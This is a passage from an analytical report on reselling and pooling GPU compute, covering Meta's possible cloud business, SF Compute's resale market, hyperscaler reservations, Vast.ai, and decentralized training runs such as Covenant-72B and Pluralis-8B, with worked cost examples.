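A company like the one in the first section will need between 40,000 and 100,000 GPUs and values each hour of use at $6. If GPUs cost $3 an hour and it can't resell any, it buys 70,000. If it expects to resell spare hours at $2, it buys 85,000. Other developers lose the chance to buy those extra 15,000 GPUs, though they may be able to rent some of them later. The company will have bought too many if other companies also have a surplus and the resale price falls. At a resale price of $1, it should have bought only 76,000.

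### Meta's plan for a cloud business

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders on 27 May 2026 that selling compute was "definitely on the table". He said outside companies asked Meta for it almost every week and offered "some premium to what we've bought it at", according to TechRadar. By the rule above, a resale price higher than the cost would justify buying every GPU Meta could get, because even unneeded ones would make a profit. Such offers indicate a severe shortage, and Meta could not count on them in later years.

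Bloomberg reported on 1 July that Meta was building a business to sell its excess computing capacity, as SpaceX already did. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* reports that Meta was weighing whether the business, reportedly called Meta Compute, would rent out raw capacity, as CoreWeave does, or sell access to AI models running on Meta's machines, including its closed model Muse Spark. Zuckerberg confirmed on 9 July that Meta was exploring the sale of compute, according to Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg*.

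Whether Meta sells raw capacity or model access matters a great deal to a developer that wants to train its own model. A tenant with raw capacity can train whatever the contract allows, whereas a customer who buys access to Muse Spark sends requests and gets answers. Meta decides which model runs and can move the chips to other work between requests. Selling model access is therefore the easier way for Meta to use chips that are idle for only a few hours, but it does not give other developers a cluster to train on.

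By July, Meta had not publicly chosen between the two. It had launched no compute service for outside customers and had published no prices for businesses, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions*. Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) reports that Meta's shares still rose by nearly 9% on the day of the Bloomberg report.

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) interprets the plan as a sign that too few people use Meta's models. That may be right, but Meta had also agreed to pay neoclouds about $48 billion for GPU capacity, which would be odd if it already had far too many chips. Zuckerberg described the sale as something Meta could do if it ended up with a surplus, and Meta had reason to prepare for one, given its expected AI-related capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

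### Start-ups that rented too much

On 3 December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take their spare capacity, according to brokers who arrange GPU deals. In McKay's (2026) *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, one broker said that a well-known start-up had begun reselling compute to other firms, although its main AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected developers to rent out their clusters whenever they were not training a model.

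This is weak evidence of a glut. Brokers profit from resales and hear mostly from companies that want to resell, and the reports don't include sellers' names or quantities. A developer may also have planned its capacity well and still rent out its cluster between training runs. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, calls the resale market small but growing.

The Information also reported that prices for multi-year rental contracts had fallen considerably. But McKay cites a TechCrunch article, published the same day as the brokers' accounts, in which several price indices showed that GPU rents were fairly steady. Those indices rely mostly on data from neoclouds, so they may not reflect hyperscalers' prices.

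Both reports can be true, because the price of a long contract depends on what people expect chips to rent for in later years. Suppose a GPU rents for $4 an hour now, and people expect it to rent for $3 next year and $2 the year after. A three-year contract is worth about $3 an hour. If those expectations fall to $2 and $1, the same contract is worth only $2.33 an hour, although today's rent is still $4.

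A start-up that signed for three years at $3 an hour could still make a profit by renting out an idle month today. If it resold the second and third years, it would get about $1.50 an hour and lose half of what it owed for them. Resale therefore works much better for covering a gap between training runs than for getting out of a contract that was too long.

Prices may fall further if developers' own customers stop increasing their spending. McKay also relays data from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI models, and Ramp, which tracks business spending. The data suggest that total AI spending has stalled, partly because prices per request have fallen without a matching rise in use.

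### What a sublease needs

A tenant usually needs its provider's permission to let anyone else use the machines. Rescale, which sells access to high-performance computing, allows customers to use its platform only for their own internal business. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit customers from renting out any part of the service, but a customer with prior authorisation may resell unused time on the company's own market. SF Compute may also suspend an account immediately if it suspects that an outsider has used the customer's login, so a start-up that shared its login with a subtenant could lose the whole cluster and still owe the rent.

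Providers have some good reasons to refuse to allow subleasing. A subtenant may be a company they would not have accepted, and a tenant with spare chips can undercut the provider's own prices. A lender that financed the cluster also relied on the original customer's credit. But a tenant that can recover some of its costs is less likely to default, and SF Compute argues that the right to sublease can raise the returns of a cluster's owner.

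The provider also has to protect each user's data from the next user, because data can remain in a GPU's memory. Verda, a GPU cloud company, now stops any process still using a GPU and wipes all of the chip's memory before giving the chip to someone else. Previously, it wiped only the memory that was already free. An informal subtenant has to trust that somebody does this, and the start-up renting out the chips may not have the hardware access needed to do it.

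Repairs are slower in a sublease because the subtenant's contract is with a start-up that can't fix the machines. The subtenant reports a broken node to the start-up, which reports it to the provider. Refund claims follow the same route. Under SF Compute's terms, a customer must claim for downtime by the seventh day of the following month, and SF Compute then has until 60 days after the end of the month in which the claim arose to decide. If other providers have similar deadlines, a subtenant that complains to the start-up on the eighth day gets nothing unless the start-up pays the refund itself.

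The subtenant also bears the risk that the start-up goes bankrupt. If the start-up stops paying the provider, the provider can turn the machines off, even if the subtenant has paid the start-up in full. A careful subtenant would ask the provider to agree in advance to take it on as a direct customer in that case, but for a week's use of 32 GPUs, the legal work could easily cost more than the compute.

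### Why leftovers are cheap

Many costs of moving to a new cluster are the same however long the rental lasts. Suppose a developer needs six hours to copy its data and test the machines, and would pay up to $4 for each productive GPU-hour. A full week leaves 162 productive hours out of 168, so the developer can pay up to $3.86 per GPU-hour rented. A 12-hour gap leaves only six productive hours, so it can pay at most $2.

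The number of GPUs matters too. A seller with 40 spare GPUs cannot take a job that needs 64, while a seller with 256 can take that job and several smaller ones. A seller whose GPUs are free only briefly also has little time to look for a better offer.

SF Compute published a simplified version of the trading rules behind givemeanode, one of its products, which buys and resells time on its market. With the example settings, the software offers up to $8 per hour for two hours on an eight-GPU machine and up to $16 per hour for a full day. Both bids are three quarters lower for time 60 days away. When the software sells idle time, its price drops from $12 to $4 within 45 minutes. The numbers are illustrative, but SF Compute wrote the rules to make money, so the way the prices vary is probably a fair guide to how a trader values unused time.

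### How San Francisco Compute fills an order

SF Compute began as an AI lab that took on too large a cluster and had to sublease it to stay in business. DCVC's *The San Francisco Compute Company* describes an earlier stage, when the company managed clusters for their owners and took a small fee on each transaction. SF Compute now also builds clusters that outside investors pay for, and runs the machines itself. Buyers of resold hours therefore deal with the company that can repair the hardware, which avoids much of the trouble with informal subleases.

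Suppose a laboratory wants 512 GPUs for three weeks. SF Compute sells them in nodes of eight, so the laboratory needs 64 nodes for 504 hours. According to SF Compute's *Orders*, it has to choose one type of hardware, the number of nodes, the start and end times, and the highest price it will pay per node-hour. If that limit is $40, or $5 per GPU-hour, SF Compute checks that the laboratory's balance and credit line would cover the order at that price, about $1.29 million.

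The software then looks for offers of the same hardware at the same times. Suppose one seller offers 32 nodes at $35 and another offers 50 at $37. If the software takes the cheapest offers first, as order books normally do, the laboratory gets all 32 of the first seller's nodes and 32 of the second's. It pays an average of $36 per node-hour, or $4.50 per GPU-hour, and $1.16 million in total.

If the two sellers had only 60 nodes between them, the laboratory would get none, because a buy order normally fills completely or not at all. This rule keeps the laboratory from paying for a cluster too small for its job. SF Compute would cancel the order immediately unless the laboratory had asked to leave it open.

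Leaving the order open can cost the laboratory more, because the order that arrived first sets the price. If a seller later offers 64 nodes at $34, the laboratory still pays its limit of $40. A patient buyer should therefore set its limit at a price it is content to pay.

An order for a single type of hardware also leaves out much of what buyers care about. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a proposed alternative, the combinatorial auction, in which buyers bid on whole packages. A laboratory could bid for 512 B200s for one week or a larger number of H100s for three weeks, and the auction would give it whichever package fitted best with everyone else's bids. On SF Compute's market, the laboratory has to compare prices itself and place one order at a time.

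Buyers and sellers do not learn each other's identities. SF Compute's *Orderbook* shows prices, quantities and dates, but not names, to anyone with an account key. SF Compute knows which accounts are trading, and its terms allow it to monitor customers' use and data for purposes such as investigating violations or answering a request from the authorities. It can also end a customer's access on 10 days' notice without a reason, so a customer could lose access partway through a three-week reservation.

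### A laboratory that finishes a week early

The laboratory's training run ends after two weeks. The laboratory has used 172,032 GPU-hours and has 86,016 left, which cost it $387,072. It can offer them for sale at a minimum price while its machines are still running, and buyers can take any part of the offer, down to one node for one minute. It can instead insist on selling all 64 nodes for the whole week. A buyer with a large job might pay more for the complete cluster, but there are fewer of these buyers.

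SF Compute deducts a fee from each sale. The fee combines a fixed amount per node-hour with a percentage of the price, and the rates vary between customers and can change. The table assumes a total fee of 10%, the rate in one of the company's sample calculations. The last column divides the laboratory's net cost by the hours it used.

| What happens to the third week | Credits after fee | Net cost | Cost per GPU-hour used |
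|---|---|---|---|
| All sold at $4.50 per GPU-hour | $348,000 | $813,000 | $4.73 |
| All sold at $3 | $232,000 | $929,000 | $5.40 |
| Half sold at $2.25 | $87,000 | $1,074,000 | $6.24 |
| None sold | $0 | $1,161,000 | $6.75 |

At a resale price of $3, the unneeded week costs the laboratory about $155,000. In effect, the laboratory paid that much to guarantee a third week on the cluster in case training went badly. If it had reserved only two weeks and tried to buy more time later, it might have had to stop the run or outbid someone else for the same machines.

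SF Compute reported in September 2026 that its customers recover an average of 25% of their spending by reselling capacity, and called this a discount. A customer who paid $4.50 per GPU-hour would have a "realized price" of $3.375. But that calculation divides the net cost by every hour purchased, including the resold ones. If the laboratory recovered 25% of its $1.16 million, each GPU-hour it used would have cost $5.06, more than the hourly price it originally paid. SF Compute acknowledges in its guide to reselling that the cost of completed work is a different figure.

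The average also suggests that customers buy much more than they use, because a customer who resells at or below the purchase price has to sell at least a quarter of its hours to recover a quarter of its money. The rule at the start of this section predicts this excess buying, since buyers who can resell should reserve more.

SF Compute pays sellers in account credits. These are worth close to their face value to a laboratory that will soon rent again, but perhaps much less to one that has finished its project. SF Compute's *Development priorities* lists reselling as a preview feature, so its details may change and the company's uptime guarantee does not cover it.

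The laboratory could also have made its reservation callable. SF Compute would then have listed the machines for resale from the start, at a price up to one and a half times the laboratory's limit price. Anyone who paid that price could have taken them, and the laboratory's work on them would have stopped with at most a minute's warning. SF Compute lets customers use callable reservations to exceed their normal purchase limits.

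This is a bad bargain for a single large training run. With a $40 limit and the highest multiple, a buyer who takes one node for an hour pays $60. After a 10% fee, the laboratory receives $54 for an hour that cost it $36. If losing that node stops the other 63 for 10 minutes, the laboratory wastes $378 of rented time. The option suits inference and small jobs that can restart separately.

### The same cluster from Amazon or Google

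The laboratory's 64 machines would exactly fill one of AWS's Capacity Blocks, which includes the fast network. AWS sets the price and charges for the block in advance. The laboratory knows before it starts that it will have the whole cluster for three weeks. But it cannot cancel or resell the last week, so if it used only the first two, a price of $4.50 per GPU-hour would come to $6.75 for each GPU-hour used, as in the last row of the table.

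A Capacity Block is the better choice if the laboratory can predict its needs well. If it expects to resell spare hours at $3 on SF Compute, each unneeded hour it books there costs it $1.80 after the fee, compared with $4.50 on AWS. If only a tenth of the hours are spare, the difference is 27 cents per GPU-hour purchased, and a better network could easily be worth that much.

Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* describe a similar product, introduced as a preview in July 2025, that lets customers reserve up to 80 GPU machines for up to 90 days. With eight GPUs in each machine, that is at most 640 GPUs.

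### What a newcomer can train

The laboratory's two-week run performs about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, given the H100's speed and the 40% utilisation assumed in the first section. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the run could train a model with 14 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. OpenAI used slightly more, about 3 × 10^23 operations, to train GPT-3 in 2020.

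| Rented capacity | Training compute | Rent at $4.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 512 H100s for two weeks | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.8 million |
| 640 H100s for 90 days | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $6 million |
| 2,048 H100s for 13 weeks | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $20 million |
| For comparison, 69 million GPU-hours | 10^26 FLOP | $312 million |

The second row is based on Google's limit, and the third on AWS's limit for one organisation. Reaching the AWS limit would take four full Capacity Blocks, which might not share one fast network. Blackwell chips would provide about 2.5 times the compute in the first three rows at the same utilisation, though they also rent for more. Even then, the largest of these reservations would provide only about a sixth of the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run.

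SF Compute's nominal limit is much higher. According to its technical documentation, a customer can request up to 10,000 nodes in one order. Those nodes would contain 80,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. But filling such an order would require sellers to offer 80,000 identical GPUs, about 36% of the number in Colossus 1, for the same five weeks. SF Compute's *Supercomputers you can sublease* advertises contracts for thousands of nodes over several years, which customers arrange with the company's staff.

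The network is a tighter constraint on large runs. According to SF Compute's *GPU clusters*, customers who want InfiniBand, a fast network for linking machines, have to contact the company for a cluster of whole physical servers. The company planned to offer InfiniBand on its ordinary virtual machines in the third quarter of 2026. SF Compute's hardware requirements specify links of at least 400 gigabits per second between H100s, compared with 25 gigabits per GPU on the general network. Without the faster links, the 512 GPUs in the example could run hundreds of small experiments but would be much slower at a single training run.

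The same requirements refer to an NVIDIA design with units of 256 GPUs, in which one of the 32 nodes in each unit manages the network. Two units leave 496 GPUs for customers, so a 512-GPU job would need part of a third unit. Larger groups in this design go up to about 2,048 GPUs. Combining many sellers' spare hours in a resale market does not physically connect the GPUs in their separate buildings.

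New customers also start with limits on how much they may reserve. *Compute quotas*, from Mithril, another GPU marketplace, illustrates this with a quota of 72 instance-hours, which allows one machine for 72 hours or four for 18. The laboratory in the example needs 32,256 machine-hours. Mithril raises quotas on request, so for a customer that can show it is able to pay, the limit mainly causes a delay.

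These routes give a start-up or university group enough capacity to adapt an existing open model, train a fairly small one from scratch or test an idea before raising money for a larger run. A broker may be able to offer a bigger cluster, with the fast network already in place, while the cluster's main tenant is between training runs. The start-up or university group would have to be ready to start when the cluster became free and finish before the tenant wanted it back.

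Short rentals are less suitable for serving a successful model, which needs GPUs every day for as long as people use it. A start-up could keep buying the next month's capacity on SF Compute, but it would compete with every other company whose products were growing. If GPUs became scarce again, tenants would keep more of their chips, so less capacity would be resold, and its price would rise.

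## Networks and marketplaces that pool idle hardware

SF Compute resells time on professionally run clusters with hundreds of GPUs. Other marketplaces accept much smaller sellers, including people with a single gaming PC. A few networks try to combine such machines into one training run.

### A small owner lists its GPUs

Suppose a film-effects studio owns three machines, each with eight NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100. It needs one machine all year and the other two only near deadlines. It could offer those two on Vast.ai, a marketplace where anyone can rent out GPUs.

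The studio installs Vast.ai's software, which tests the machines and publishes their chip type, memory, connection speed and reliability record. The studio sets a price per GPU-hour and an end date for the offer. Renters search the listings, choose a machine and load their own software onto it. They pay from prepaid credit, and Vast.ai takes a commission and passes the rest to the studio.

The listing's end date determines how soon the studio can have its chips back. The studio can remove its listing at any time, but existing rentals may run until the end date. An end date three days away lets the studio have its chips back for its next deadline but deters renters with two-week jobs. Vast.ai also has interruptible rentals, a form of spot capacity in which renters bid for a GPU and lose it when someone else bids more.

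Cruz prices a rented A100 at $1.25 an hour in *Orion-100B*. If renters use the studio's 16 spare GPUs 60% of the time at that price, they pay about $8,800 a month. Assuming the marketplace keeps a quarter and electricity costs $600, the studio is left with about $6,000. It would earn roughly half as much if the machines were busy only 30% of the time.

The studio doesn't normally know what its renters are computing. But it physically controls the machines, and the A100 lacks the H100's confidential computing, so a determined owner could copy a renter's data or model. A renter with valuable secrets would do better to pay more for a cloud company with a reputation to lose.

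Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, gathers GPUs from many suppliers and offers them through one platform. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* puts its customers at more than 6,000 and its 2026 revenue at $100 million, from GPU rentals, managed training, inference and machines for running code safely. In July 2026, investors including NVIDIA's venture arm valued the company at $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). The company now mainly helps customers adapt existing open models, which takes far less compute than training new ones.

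### Checking that an owner did the work

A renter soon notices if a machine doesn't work. Checking the work is harder for a network that pays owners to contribute to a shared model, because an owner could send in random numbers and ask for payment.

Bittensor, a blockchain network, pays for work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Each of its many subnets rewards a different kind of work. "Miners" contribute hardware, and "validators" score what the miners submit. On subnet 3, miners trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that its developers announced in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the validator chose which miners' work to use.

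Each miner trained on text that the network had assigned to it and uploaded a proposed change to the model. The validator tested the model on a small batch of text with and without the change:

score = error without the change − error with the change

A miner could still copy someone else's upload instead of training, so the validator tested each change on the miner's assigned text and on other text. Real training should help most with the text the miner trained on, so a miner whose change helped more with other text received a negative score. The validator also scaled changes to a similar size so no single miner could dominate the result.

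The network kept more miners than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that left. On average, 24.4 miners submitted work in each round and the network used the work of 16.9, so nearly a third of the submissions contributed nothing to the model.

Checking hardware owners' work is easier when they only run a model. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect let untrusted machines generate a model's practice answers, while trusted machines used those answers to improve the model. Its verification method, TOPLOC, requires each owner to attach a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A checker then runs the finished answer through the same model and compares the fingerprints. This takes much less time than generating the answer, because the checker processes all the words at once instead of producing them one by one.

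### Paying for answers instead of hours

Many developers want answers from an open model and don't care which GPU produces them. On an inference marketplace, they pay per token, and a router sends each request to one of several suppliers.

By default, OpenRouter favours suppliers without recent outages and picks among them at random, with chances proportional to 1 / price². If three such suppliers charged $0.40, $0.50 and $0.80 per million tokens for the same model, they would get about 53%, 34% and 13% of the requests. A small price cut can therefore bring a supplier many more customers, and buyers can switch suppliers between requests.

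The supplier bears the whole risk of low demand. Suppose a supplier rents a machine with eight GPUs that can produce 10,000 tokens a second, and sells the tokens at $0.50 per million. At full load, the machine earns $18 an hour, or $2.25 per GPU. At half load, it earns about $1.13 per GPU, but the rent stays the same. A supplier under this pressure may be tempted to substitute a smaller or less precise version of the model, which a buyer can't easily detect from a single answer. Fingerprints like TOPLOC's could expose the substitution if the marketplace required them.

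Buyers also give up some privacy. The router passes their requests to the supplier's machine for processing, so both companies could read them unless the supplier uses confidential computing. Buyers may not know in advance who the supplier will be.

Many inference start-ups own no chips. They lease GPUs from cloud companies and resell the capacity. In 2026, they found it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and some began buying their own hardware, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. A start-up that leases has a serious problem if its cloud provider runs out of GPUs or keeps them for its own models.

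Whether buying also saves money depends on how busy the chips are. In the neocloud example earlier in the report, each GPU cost $50,000, including networking, plus about $1 an hour for power, buildings and staff. Over four years, that comes to $2.43 an hour before interest. Renting on demand at $3 an hour costs less than buying if the start-up needs the GPU less than 81% of the time. At $4, the threshold falls to 61%. A start-up would do best to buy enough GPUs for its steady demand and rent more at busy times. Buying could still turn out badly if rents keep falling, as they have since November 2026.

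### Training over slow connections

Training is much harder than inference to spread over scattered machines, because groups of GPUs normally exchange their corrections after every step.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to exchange them far less often. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It then trains alone for *H* steps, typically several hundred. If θ stands for the parameters at the start and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the versions that the *k* sites end up with, the average change is

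Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / *k*

and the next shared version is

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt is a rule for applying the change, Δ. If it only subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of all the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the previous changes. All the sites then start again from the new model.

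The amount of data each site sends is

parameters × bytes per parameter × number of steps / *H*

For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 20 gigabytes, which takes a little over five minutes to send at 500 megabits per second. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps. Exchanging after every step would add nearly nine hours to send two terabytes, so the GPUs would be working about 7% of the time. Exchanging once per 100 steps would raise that to 88%.

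INTELLECT-1 did slightly worse than this estimate. Lidin and colleagues report that its exchanges took 8.3 minutes on average, which left the GPUs working 82% of the time, even though it sent only one byte per parameter. Each site has to receive other sites' changes as well as send its own, and the slowest connection delays the rest.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight sites and 500 steps between exchanges. Their main model, which had 150 million parameters, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of compute and 500 times more communication. The models they tested were very small, and the method becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites later research in which going from one site to eight was equivalent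 to losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extends that trend to estimate that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as many operations as training in one data centre.

Covenant-72B combined local training with compression. After 30 local steps, each miner divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It used 2 bits for each number and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. The miner stored what it had left out and added most of it to its changes in the next round, so small but persistent corrections were eventually sent. Together, the 30 local steps and the compression reduced each miner's uploads by a factor of about 4,400.

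Even so, each upload was about two gigabytes, and a miner had to download those of up to 20 others. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But downloading 20 uploads, or 40 gigabytes, in 70 seconds requires about nine times that speed. The limit may have applied to each of a miner's eight GPUs, or the miners may have had faster connections than the paper describes. Either way, an ordinary home connection would have been too slow.

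### The largest shared runs

The table estimates total FLOP with the rule used earlier, six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Total FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | Approved companies and individuals |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | — | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved providers |
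| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to about 160 B200s contributing at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, open to anyone |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10^20 | Several providers, rented for the run |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open to anyone, plus a few of the developer's own |

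Prime Intellect, which specialises in computing spread across many locations, relied on donated compute for INTELLECT-1. The donors listed in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) include the AI company Hugging Face, SemiAnalysis and about 20 people known only by their online names. The company spread INTELLECT-2 more widely, using over 800 machines to generate practice answers for an existing model with 32 billion parameters. But it trained the third and largest model in the series, which has more than 100 billion parameters, on a single cluster.

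Nous Research, a developer of open models, trained Consilience on Psyche, its network for shared training. Psyche uses a blockchain to coordinate the machines, but Nous Research chose the compute providers itself at first, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. Consilience was weak for its size. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, which is about the same as guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research announced the end of the run, said it had shown that the method worked at scale, and turned to smaller experiments and to improving existing models.

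Psyche did better at the latter. Nous Research started with a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance and trained two versions of it further, one conventionally and one on 24 Psyche machines in several data centres. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche version trained about as fast and scored higher on the company's tests. This is only one pair of runs, and they used different optimisers, so the higher score may have little to do with the network. Still, the result suggests that slow links between data centres need not make a model worse.

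Covenant-72B was the largest of the shared runs by total compute, and the first near this scale that anyone could join without approval. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned for 2026.

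Some other 2026 projects used models with more parameters but trained them much less. Orion-100B ran for about two days before Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped it to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that another Bittensor subnet demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines connected over the internet. A demonstration like this shows that the model fits on the network, but the model may still be very far from fully trained.

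### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest shared runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the frontier models of the time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B still took only about a thousandth of that. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the 110,000 GPUs that Google leases from SpaceX could complete Covenant-72B's training in about 72 minutes.

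The gap in speed is even larger. The largest data centres in Epoch AI's comparison could do about 3 × 10^20 useful operations a second, more than 4,000 times as many as the Covenant network. The batch size, number of miners and length of a round imply that the network processed about 157,000 tokens a second when training Covenant-72B, or 7 × 10^16 useful operations a second. Epoch AI credited it with 9 × 10^17, but at that speed the run would have taken six days, rather than the 81 or more days of uninterrupted training it needed.

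The network also ran its GPUs at only about 20% of the peak speed of the B200, a Blackwell chip, before counting the miners whose work the validator rejected. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but this is the share of time that GPUs were not waiting for communication. Lockwood describes a conventional run that used 8,192 B200s for 459 hours, about 50 times as many chips as contributed to Covenant-72B at any one time.

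Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in shared training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, shared runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth has recently slowed to about fivefold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed over a year earlier. At that rate, shared runs would grow only about as fast as frontier runs.

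There is enough hardware in the world for much larger runs. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if every operation went to training. Bitcoin miners' equipment and buildings are worth around $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money could pay for a data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. People will contribute a lot of hardware to a popular cause or a profitable coin, but machines training a model together must exchange gigabytes of data, which Folding@home and Bitcoin mining don't require. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that developers will gather enough compute for it this decade. Shared runs could still produce useful open models beyond the reach of rules that rely on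 training taking place in large data centres.

Low-communication training may also help the companies that already own the most chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides a run into groups of chips that train independently. A central program merges their results once enough groups have sent them. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single group did useful work 40% of the time even when it could continue without its failed parts, compared with 86% for 16 groups. A company with several large sites could use this method to train one model across all of them. It might have made Colossus 1 more useful for training Grok, despite the site's poor links to SpaceX's other campuses.

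### What a small owner can join

The film studio could not have taken part in Covenant-72B because each miner had to hold and train a full copy of the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their corrections and the optimiser's records, or about 1,150 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. Eight B200s have more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while one of the studio's machines has 640. A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes could train a model of only 1.5 billion parameters this way. Anyone was allowed to join Covenant-72B, but Cruz estimates that the required machine cost about $50 an hour to rent.

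Pluralis Research and Macrocosmos avoid this limit by splitting the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, processed its part of the calculation and passed the result on over the internet. Pluralis compressed these results about 100-fold because the machines would otherwise have spent most of their time sending data.

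The studio's A100s could have contributed to such a run. If the studio needed one back, the network would send its work to another machine holding the same stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. Owners could therefore take back their chips at any time, with much less disruption than recalling part of a conventional leased cluster would cause.

Splitting the model lets smaller machines join but doesn't make them fast. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which about 22 H100s could have matched at 40% utilisation. Renting enough H100s for the whole calculation would cost about $54,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The contributors' machines may have been idle anyway, but a developer with that much money could get the same result from three eight-GPU servers without building a network of 330 machines.

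The advantage of shared training in Orion-100B is that a person can join with a single GPU, which costs $1.25 an hour. Cruz argues that this kind of training is cheaper, because 16 scattered A100s cost $20 an hour and a Covenant miner's eight B200s cost $50. But the B200s have about four times the combined peak speed, so at these prices an operation on the A100s costs about 60% more, even before counting the time lost to slow connections.

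These networks also depend on central services. Covenant-72B's developers acknowledged in Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* that a validator's crashes could put miners out of sync with one another. In the Pluralis run, a single program decided which machines to admit and which stage each would hold. Avraham and colleagues write that no party ever has the complete model, but Pluralis also ran the service that saved copies of it during training, and whoever controls the saved copies of all seven stages could presumably put them together. GPU owners can leave at any time but have little say over what the network trains.

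### Who pays for the work

A studio that lists its idle GPUs on Vast.ai gets paid when someone rents them. Bittensor pays its miners in newly created coins, which are worth whatever investors will pay for them. Those payments can keep thousands of GPUs running even if nobody wants what they produce.

Running 24.4 miners for 81 days at $50 an hour each would cost about $2.4 million. Performing the same number of operations on rented B200s, at 40% utilisation and the same hourly rate, would cost roughly $825,000. The developers gave Covenant-72B away, so sales did not cover these costs. Miners took part because they expected the coins to be worth more than their expenses.

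A fall in the coin's price can quickly make mining unprofitable. TAO fell by 10.9% in one day in November 2026, and *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the drop to a general retreat from cryptocurrencies. A miner who spent $50 an hour to earn coins worth $54 would have gone from making $4 an hour to losing about $2, even though the work was just as useful. If enough miners left as a result, a training run would slow down or stop.

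Subnet 3 also lost its operators, the Covenant team. By April 2026, they had left Bittensor, sold about $10 million in coins and dismissed the network's decentralisation as a show, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that the developer who rebuilt the subnet promised a trillion-parameter model.

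The new subnet, Teutonic, replaced joint training with a contest. Miners tried to improve the current best model, and whoever had the best one received all of the subnet's coins until someone beat it. By August, the contest had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of the promised trillion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 challenges, of which 203 succeeded, so about nine in ten earned the challenger nothing. The contest rewards miners who can afford to train alone and lose several times, and it doesn't combine their GPUs into a larger machine.

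The model looks good for its size, averaging 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But nobody had independently reproduced the scores, and the developers did not identify the training data or say whether they had checked it for test questions. The model, which miners had received coins to produce, showed 181 downloads in a month on its download page. That is a poor measure of total use, but it gives little sign of wide demand.

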